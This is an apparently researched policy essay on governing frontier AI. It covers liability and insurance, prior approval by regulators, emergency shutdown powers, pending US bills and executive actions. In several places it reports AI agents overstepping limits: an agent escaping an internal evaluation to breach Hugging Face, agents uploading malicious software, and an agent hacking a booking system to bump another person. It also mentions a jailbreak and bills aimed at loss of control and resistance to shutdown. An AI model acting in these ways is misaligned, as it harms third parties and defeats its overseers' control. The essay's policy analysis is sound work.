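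To improve those odds, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for accelerating technologies that help people defend themselves ahead of those that help them do harm. According to Unchained, in an earlier essay on the subject he preferred a security-minded open-source movement to closed corporations. But he worries that superintelligent AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity, and he doesn't trust openness alone to prevent it. According to Coinlive's summary of the 2025 essay, he would make users, deployers and developers liable for harm and build a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism into industrial AI hardware.

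In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that advanced models could help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people and that society can't yet reliably prevent it. But she too doubts that anyone can keep such models scarce, so she proposes "adaptation buffers", periods in which society builds defences before a new capability becomes common. A developer that publishes a model's weights at once gives up that time, so Toner's argument supports eventual access better than it supports immediate open release.

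### Negligence and strict liability

Markets give a company reasons to avoid harming its customers, but much weaker reasons to avoid harming anyone else. Economists call such a harm an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. Liability is meant to make the company pay that cost.

Under the rule of negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes a formula that American courts often use, named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if

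$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm and $L$ the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the useful comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the expected harm it prevents, as Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, puts it. Suppose monitoring software that costs $5 million would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 2% to 1%. It would prevent $10 million of harm on average, so a company that went without it would be negligent. A company that took this and every other worthwhile precaution would owe nothing, even if the loss occurred.

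Under negligence law, a person harmed by an AI agent may struggle to show which precaution the company failed to take. The European technology think tank interface notes that agents' unpredictability makes it hard to prove that anyone could have prevented the harm. Strict liability removes this problem by making the company pay however careful it was. It also gives the company a reason to consider whether to release the agent at all, whereas a negligence case usually depends on how carefully the company released it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) identifies the choice between negligence and strict liability as a core dispute over agents.

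Courts must also decide which party pays. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Pixel Envy's *A.I. and Liability*, thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, which could make the user responsible in this case. By contrast, interface would move responsibility towards developers as agents become more autonomous, much as British law moves it from the occupant of a self-driving car to the companies behind it. interface's rule seems better for the fitness class, since the user asked for something harmless and only the developer could have trained or restricted the agent differently. Schneier's rule works better for a business that chooses AI over staff to save money.

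Legal scholars disagree about how much the law must change. A writer in Lawfare argues that existing rules on negligence and defective products need only targeted adjustments. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, finds very few legal remedies for harm when a company makes an unsafe AI product. Both may be right if the adjustments are feasible but legislators have not made them yet.

### When the company cannot pay

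Liability alone would not have stopped the trillion-dollar company in the earlier example, because a court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses injurers, including firms, who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) uses the same kind of model to show that such injurers take too little care and engage in the dangerous activity too often.

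A second invented release shows how large the effect can be. It brings $10 billion in benefit, of which the firm keeps $2 billion, and it might cause $1 trillion in harm. The firm can pay at most $50 billion. Each party should accept the release as long as its gain exceeds the probability of harm times its own loss, so its cutoff is the gain divided by the loss:

| Whose gains and losses count | Gain | Loss if the harm occurs | Refuse above |
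|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $10bn | $1tn | 1% |
| The firm, with $50bn to lose | $2bn | $50bn | 4% |
| The firm, with full liability and unlimited funds | $2bn | $1tn | 0.2% |

Between 1% and 4%, the firm would go ahead with a release that society should refuse, even under strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm that had taken every reasonable precaution might owe nothing and could release the model whatever the risk.

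Making the firm liable for all the harm would not fix this, even if it could pay. At a 0.5% chance of harm, the release is worthwhile for society, because the expected harm is $5 billion and the benefit is $10 billion. But the firm would refuse to release, because it would bear all $5 billion of the expected harm and keep only $2 billion of the benefit. This gives some support to the concern that heavy liability would stifle useful AI.

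In this example, the firm's cutoff would match society's if the firm had $200 billion at stake. Legislators could try to get closer to that by requiring insurance. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) compares this with car insurance, where careful drivers get discounts and compulsory cover guarantees victims some compensation. An AI insurer could likewise charge less to developers who meet safety standards. But Shavell's 2005 analysis shows that insurance improves care only when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, careless firms pay the same premium as careful ones, and cover makes the problem worse.

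Insurers would therefore need deep access to a developer's models and staff. They would also have to price catastrophes that have never happened, and no insurer is certain to have $200 billion to pay out. Compulsory cover would be hardest on the people Howard wants to help. A university group that gives away its model weights has no revenue from them to pay a premium, so the rule might effectively ban open release by everyone except rich companies. Without the rule, that group could cause a disaster and have almost no money to compensate the victims.

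### Harms that nobody can undo or trace

Leaving AI to markets and courts works best if people can recover from a harm and trace it to whoever caused it. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) treats injurers who escape suit as a separate problem from injurers who cannot pay. The two problems can combine. In the invented example, if victims could trace the harm only half the time, the firm's expected payment would halve and its cutoff would rise from 4% to 8%.

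Investigators traced the July attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI's help. The company gave three outside researchers access to information about it, and they published a 91-page report. Platformer notes that no rule required OpenAI to make so much detail public. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention an earlier attack in which OpenAI agents tried to upload malicious software to a code repository. Its details surfaced only in September. A court can order a company to hand over its records, but the victim first has to know which company to sue. Supporters of liability therefore have good reason to support incident-reporting laws, and Kapoor and Narayanan favour transparency and auditing requirements.

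Open weights make tracing harder because people can run the model without leaving records with the developer. In a crash that many firms' systems cause together, there may be no single culprit. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, a court may identify everyone involved and still be unable to compensate the victims adequately.

Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that a veto doesn't make such harms recoverable either. If a veto delays a capability by a few months and society does nothing in the meantime, the same attack happens later. They also argue that the 2026 incidents were an early warning. The public learned of the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which gives society a chance to respond before agents become more dangerous.

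Those incidents have nevertheless changed their position. In the September essay they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies govern themselves. The admission about testing matters most. Their case for controlling AI at the point of use assumed that the risks would arise there, but malpractice law and device regulators do nothing about an agent that escapes before any customer has used it.

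Some dangers are also more likely than others to give early warning. An agent that breaks out of a company's test environment leaves records on that company's servers, and the first few escapes may do little damage. With a biological weapon, the outbreak could be the first thing anyone notices. For a risk like that, temporarily limiting access is worthwhile if governments use the time to build defences. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

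## The case for a regulator that can refuse release

Even critics of licensing accept that delaying a release is sometimes worthwhile. If it is, somebody needs the legal power to delay it. Supporters of a statutory regulator would give that power to a public body that legislators create, fund and limit by law.

Governments can already keep other dangerous products off the market. In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, or put a new type of airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reports that Dario Amodei made the same comparison in a June 2026 essay. He argued that frontier models should go through rigorous tests and audits, and that the government should block or reverse releases that fall short. In *Controlling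 AI*, Marcus (2023) called for developers to show that benefits outweigh risks before they deploy any AI at large scale.

The thalidomide case shows how a regulator that can refuse release can prevent harm. Starting in 1960, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly declined to clear the drug because the safety data did not satisfy her. It was later found to cause severe birth defects. It injured thousands of children in countries that had allowed it, but very few in the United States. Any compensation that courts later awarded the families could not undo the injuries.

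A statute would also bind the officials, because it can set what they must prove, how long an order lasts and where a company can appeal. The June order that made Anthropic shut out foreign nationals relied on export controls, which Congress did not write for this purpose. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it a serious problem when the executive uses legally questionable powers not designed for frontier AI and gives the company no due process. It wants Congress to fix this as soon as possible. Finally, a regulator's staff earn nothing from a release, so they lack the developer's main reason to risk other people's safety.

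### How prior approval would work

No US bill with a published text would require permission before every frontier release. The most detailed published bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), does contain thresholds and procedures that lawmakers could reuse in a prior-approval law.

Legislators would first have to decide who needs approval. The bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Officials can estimate this number before the model exists, but a dangerous model may need less computing power as methods improve. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to equally dangerous models below it. China's proposed export licences partly avoid this problem because they also cover models that rank among the world's ten best.

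They would also have to decide when approval is necessary. American drug companies need the FDA's clearance before they test a new drug on people, and again before they sell it. An AI law could similarly require one approval before a developer's staff use a model widely and another before customers do. A law that required only the second approval would leave decisions about internal deployment to the developer.

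Testers would check a model for the dangers listed in the statute. The FRONTIER Act lists three: providing help that is not publicly available with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons; committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of its developer or users. Testers would need access to the model with and without its safeguards, because a safeguard may fail or someone may steal the weights.

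The standard of proof is harder to settle. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause a disaster, so a regulator that demanded such proof would in effect ban frontier models. A more workable rule would require the developer to show that competent testers looked for each danger and did not find it, or that the safeguards held when skilled people attacked them.

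A deadline keeps officials from refusing a model by doing nothing, but legislators must decide what happens if officials miss it. When Kelsey was reviewing thalidomide, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so she had to keep objecting. Silence could reasonably count as approval for a model on the developer's own servers, since the developer can still withdraw it, but it should count as refusal for open weights, because their release can't be reversed.

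A developer could appeal a refusal in court, but judges rarely redo the technical assessment. They mostly ask whether the agency followed the law and gave sensible reasons, so an appeal protects a developer better against an official who acts in bad faith than against one who misreads a test.

### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can approve a dangerous model or refuse a useful one. Let $p$ be the probability that a model is dangerous, $d$ the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, and $f$ the share of safe models that the regulator wrongly refuses. If a dangerous release costs $L$ and the refusal of a safe model costs $B$, a system of prior approval is worthwhile when

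$$p \times d \times L > (1-p) \times f \times B$$

Suppose one model in 1,000 is dangerous and would cause $1 trillion of harm, each wrongful refusal costs $5 billion in delayed benefits, and the tests flag one safe model in ten as dangerous.

| Policy for 1,000 models | Safe models refused | Benefit lost | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all of them | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse all of them | 999 | About $5tn | $1tn |
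| Use tests that catch 90% of dangerous models | About 100 | About $500bn | $900bn |
| Use tests that catch 50% of dangerous models | About 100 | About $500bn | $500bn |

In this invented case, prior approval is clearly worthwhile with good tests but only breaks even with tests that catch half the dangerous models. Even with the good tests, about 99 of every 100 refusals would block harmless models, so a regulator doing its job well would still look overcautious nearly every time it refused a release. The example also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm altogether. The figures in the last column would be lower if a rival soon released a similar model.

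Officials have an incentive to refuse release, because the public blames them when a product they approved causes a disaster, while people who would have benefited from a delayed product often never find out. Appeals push officials the other way, since a developer will challenge a refusal and nobody has the same motive to challenge an approval. Amodei seems aware of the incentive to refuse, since in the essay that compares AI with drugs, he also suggests reforms to help the FDA approve AI-discovered drugs faster.

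### Power to stop a model in an emergency

An emergency power leaves ordinary releases alone and lets officials step in when they see a serious danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The harm at stake must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The procedure has four steps:

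1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
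4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who do so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims, so a company could lose 45 days of business before any judge examined the evidence. An official with a grudge could do serious damage in that time. The bill limits this risk by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts and by requiring the Secretary to send every order to Congress within three days.

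Prior approval and an emergency power differ mainly in who loses when the evidence is thin. Under prior approval, a developer stays off the market until it makes its case, while an emergency power leaves the model available until the government makes a case against it. An emergency power suits models that a company can switch off. It works poorly for open weights, because the order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the model.

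### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed an alternative called regulatory markets. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must buy the services of one of these companies, which compete on price and method. The government checks their results and revokes the licences of those that fail. Hadfield and Clark hope competition will produce better ways to test AI than a government office would invent.

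The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this idea. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would see unredacted records, question staff and report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan is adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The verifier could not itself block a release, so it would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could have.

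The obvious danger is that developers will choose lenient verifiers. Very few companies meet the bill's size test, so a verifier might depend on one or two clients for most of its income. To counter this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest rules, and verifiers can lose their licence if models they verified turn out to be inadequately protected. But a catastrophe might be the first sign that a verifier was careless, and revoking its licence then would be too late. The bill also shields verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over such a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be careful. Supporters can reply that few firms would take the work if a single mistake could bankrupt them.

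### The bills before Congress

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the introduction of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to June, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives 23 July. The June text was a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, later divided it into separate bills.

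The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), also dated 23 July, would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. If an incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as denied if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

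Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz are negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would let the government block the release of certain models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also place a duty of care on developers, requiring them to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

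Anthropic has written its own bill, which became public in October. Under it, CNA reports, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other federal body could suspend one. A company spokesperson told The Business Times (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*) that the bill represents the Advanced AI Framework, the policy proposals Anthropic published with Amodei's June essay. The essay sounds stricter than the reported bill. It would have the government stop any frontier model that fails to meet high safety standards, while the bill would let a judge stop one only if it poses an imminent risk of mass harm.

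| Proposal | Trigger for stopping a model | Who decides | Role of the courts | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage | Secretary of Commerce | District court in Washington reviews final orders | Bars new duties on developers over risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
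| FRONTIER Act, November rework | No bill text yet | No bill text yet | No bill text yet | Keeps stricter state laws and overrides weaker ones |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A past incident, such as loss of control, resistance to shutdown, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100m in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | Appeals court in Washington reviews orders | No preemption clause |
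| Senate draft | A finding that an advanced model is unsafe; details unsettled | Federal government; agency not reported | Companies can challenge a decision in federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | The judge issues the order | Not reported |

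The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use nearly the same thresholds but differ on when a judge gets involved. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act within hours, and the company could challenge the decision in court afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge first. That protects a company from a hostile administration, though it could cause a harmful delay if an AI agent has already escaped human control.

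Both would also limit the rest of the executive. The FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could perhaps get around this by giving another reason, such as export control.

The hardest argument so far has been over whether federal law should override state AI laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the original preemption clause. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the June draft would turn a federal minimum for state laws into a maximum. The sponsors narrowed the clause in July, according to Capitol Releases, and in November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws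 remain in force.

Industry groups prefer a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an analysis by the trade group's chief economist, who counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. He estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. Conflicting rules do impose costs, but preemption makes sense only if the federal rules are good enough to replace the state laws. In exchange for preemption, the July bill offers an emergency power and verifiers, which California's law lacks. It would also stop states from trying prior approval, even if Congress never tried it.

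Other proposals cover different decision rights. Crowell & Moring describe a plan by Senator Mark Warner for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to lead the testing and verification of models. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models that can recursively improve themselves. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist, and employees who deploy unauthorised systems would face criminal penalties. His bill may come closer to prior approval than anything in the table. Two other bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents.

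### One breach under each proposal

The July breach of Hugging Face is a useful test because OpenAI had not released the model responsible, and the attack began during an internal evaluation.

The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies to companies that offer their systems to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that either condition could exclude the breach. The sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill, but Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

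The government has some room to argue that the bill covers this breach. OpenAI sells other large models, so it may count as a covered company regardless of this model's status. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agent reached the internet. A court might agree. But it would be odd to pass a law in response to a breach and leave unclear whether the law applies to it, when a short amendment could settle the question.

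The FRONTIER Act does better on reporting. It treats loss of control as a critical safety incident, even during tests, and requires the developer to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, compared with 15 days under the Kill Switch Act. Commerce could then demand an extra assessment from the developer's verifier. Suspending the model would be harder, even though the bill covers internal use. The Secretary would have to find an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and one intrusion into a software platform might not establish such a risk.

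Anthropic's draft sets much the same threshold but also requires convincing a judge. Under the Senate draft, a power to block releases would not apply to a model still being tested. A duty of care might cover careless testing, depending on how the senators define a product.

Prior approval would have helped only if it had been required before internal use, and even then it might have come too late. Someone has to test whether a model can hack before anyone can decide whether to approve it, and in this case the test itself was the dangerous event. A regulator that requires such tests therefore also needs rules for containing them.

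### Capture, weak expertise and delay

Regulators sometimes come to serve the companies they oversee. Marcus warned in 2023 that large technology companies might write rules that entrench their own position, and Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of doing this. Anthropic has since added to the concern by drafting a bill that would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

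One reply is that developers have even more influence without a regulator, because they then decide alone. Size thresholds reduce the danger to competition. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up would not have to hire a verifier, and the largest companies would pay most of the cost. Companies would also have to publish redacted assessments, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. These measures protect less against political capture. The Secretary of Commerce, whom the President can dismiss at will, would appoint the official who licenses verifiers. A commission whose members had fixed terms would be more independent of the White House, though the President might resist it for that reason.

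A regulator's lack of expertise is a more serious objection, because the value of prior approval depends heavily on the tests. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The approval had given airlines and passengers more confidence than the aircraft deserved. AI developers themselves struggle to tell which thresholds their models have crossed, and a new agency would start with less knowledge and pay lower salaries.

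But a regulator only has to recognise when the developer's evidence is inadequate, which doesn't require understanding the model better than the developer does. It can refuse approval until better evidence arrives, as Kelsey did. It can also charge fees, hire outside specialists and demand the same access that the developer's employees have. This argument is stronger for prior approval than for emergency powers, where officials must make the case themselves that a model is dangerous.

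A standard FDA review takes about ten months, and an AI review that long would often end after the model had been replaced. OpenAI replaced its cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within seven weeks. Reviewers could work faster if they followed a developer continuously, as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would, because they would already know its systems when a new model arrived. A small group of customers could also use the model during the review, if it ran only on the developer's servers.

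Setting up the regulator takes time as well. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if officials met every deadline, the largest companies might operate without a verifier for about 18 months after the bill became law. The bill sets no waiting period for emergency orders, so the Secretary could issue them during that time, but would have to decide whether a model was dangerous without a verifier's report.

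## The case for control by the national security executive

The President and his security officials don't need a new law to stop a frontier model, as they showed in June 2026. Supporters of leaving control with them think that a frontier model is more like a weapon than a medicine, and that officials who already deal with weapons, spies and secrets should therefore decide who may use it.

These officials have information that nobody else in the debate can get. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign service is trying to steal a model's weights, or that attackers have found a way around its safeguards, and it often can't tell the developer how it knows. Officials can also act within a day, and they have long experience with similar controls. The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, such as advanced chips, and can require a licence for a single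 foreign customer or a whole country. There is also a democratic argument, since voters choose the President but not a company's chief executive.

### From a government project to control over access

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and then become far more capable than people, giving the country that had it a decisive military advantage. He argued that a start-up couldn't protect such a system from Chinese spies. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would lead a project to build it, probably in partnership with AI companies, much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also thought this would be safer than private control, because a constitution, courts and a chain of command constrain officials, while the head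 of a company could direct a superintelligence with few checks.

Much of this case depends on the military advantage being large and lasting. If rivals can match the best models within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, a government project would gain less from its lead. Protecting the weights would still make sense, since a theft could wipe out even a short lead.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or surpasses people. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states would see such a project as a threat and might sabotage it. But they wanted the government to control advanced chips and help keep model weights away from terrorists and rivals. In 2026 companies still built and owned the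 models, but the government began to influence who could use them.

### The order of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (Brennan Center 2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check the nationality of the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable.

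Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, gives the company's side. The letter cited national security but gave no details of the threat. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. The technique consisted mainly of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, previously known flaws, all of which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

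The company also disputed the standard behind the order. Testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic believes that no developer can yet make a model immune to narrow jailbreaks, so requiring a model's withdrawal whenever one is found would stop nearly all releases. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

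Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and the government may have known something it didn't share. But the order was poorly suited to the danger as Anthropic understood it, because an American could use the same jailbreak.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent these "is informed" letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but an order covering every foreigner was unprecedented.

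The order was also a sharp reversal for the administration, which had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind President Biden's AI export rule because it would burden companies. Some observers suspected that officials were targeting Anthropic, already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Just Security points out that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing its concerns and saying whether other companies' models had the same weakness.

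The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. The episode showed that the executive can act in hours, but outsiders still can't judge whether it was right to do so. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a very critical analysis from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

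### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June, ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Officials had been arguing about it since April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, had suggested licensing models the way the FDA approves medicines. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted this. Under the final text, developers share frontier models with the government voluntarily, within a 30-day period before release.

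Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the same section provides for a government benchmark for judging when a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would also need. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, CEI, a free-market think tank, welcomes the rejection of licensing but worries that officials will decide which models count as frontier models and which "trusted partners" get access to them.

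Later events supported that worry. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and said officials had requested it. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the voluntary programme had in effect become an involuntary system of prior approval.

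The government was also reported to be deciding which customers got access to models. Anthropic had decided who could use the original Mythos model for cyber defence through its own scheme, Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar one called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report of 17 July, based on two unnamed people, that both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary and denied that it approves releases.

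The denial may be legally correct, because no statute let officials refuse GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market with a private letter. A company in that position will find it hard to refuse a request, whether or not the official means it as a threat.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for these reviews and decided not to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to countries such as Britain, whose testers had examined Fable before its release.

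### The Super Intelligence task force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump wants the force to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This consultation would be broad for a body led by an intelligence chief, but it would not give any of these groups a vote.

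The task force also has to settle disputes inside the government. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the Cabinet as fiercely divided over AI. In November the Justice Department set up a separate task force to work with Clayton's. Its job is to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

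Members of Clayton's task force attended the 3 December meeting on the White House accord. At the meeting, CNA reports, they and the companies repeated a government assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography pose no immediate, widespread threat. Intelligence agencies are well placed to make this kind of judgement. A company that finds a weakness in encryption can't easily tell whether a foreign government has already found it.

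Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A company can fail to cooperate without having a dangerous model, so this standard gives officials far more discretion than a threshold for catastrophic risk would.

### Who decides how the military uses Claude

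Michael is also under secretary of war for research and engineering, and he negotiated with Anthropic in its dispute with the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense. They disagreed about who could set conditions on a model after its release. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, while the department wanted to decide on every lawful use.

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the defence department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The department had asked in autumn 2025 for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining limits but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of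 Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that the people who wrote existing surveillance law had not foreseen what AI could do.

On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. As Lin pointed out, the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

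Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
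| Free-speech claim | Accepted: the government had retaliated against a critic | Rejected |

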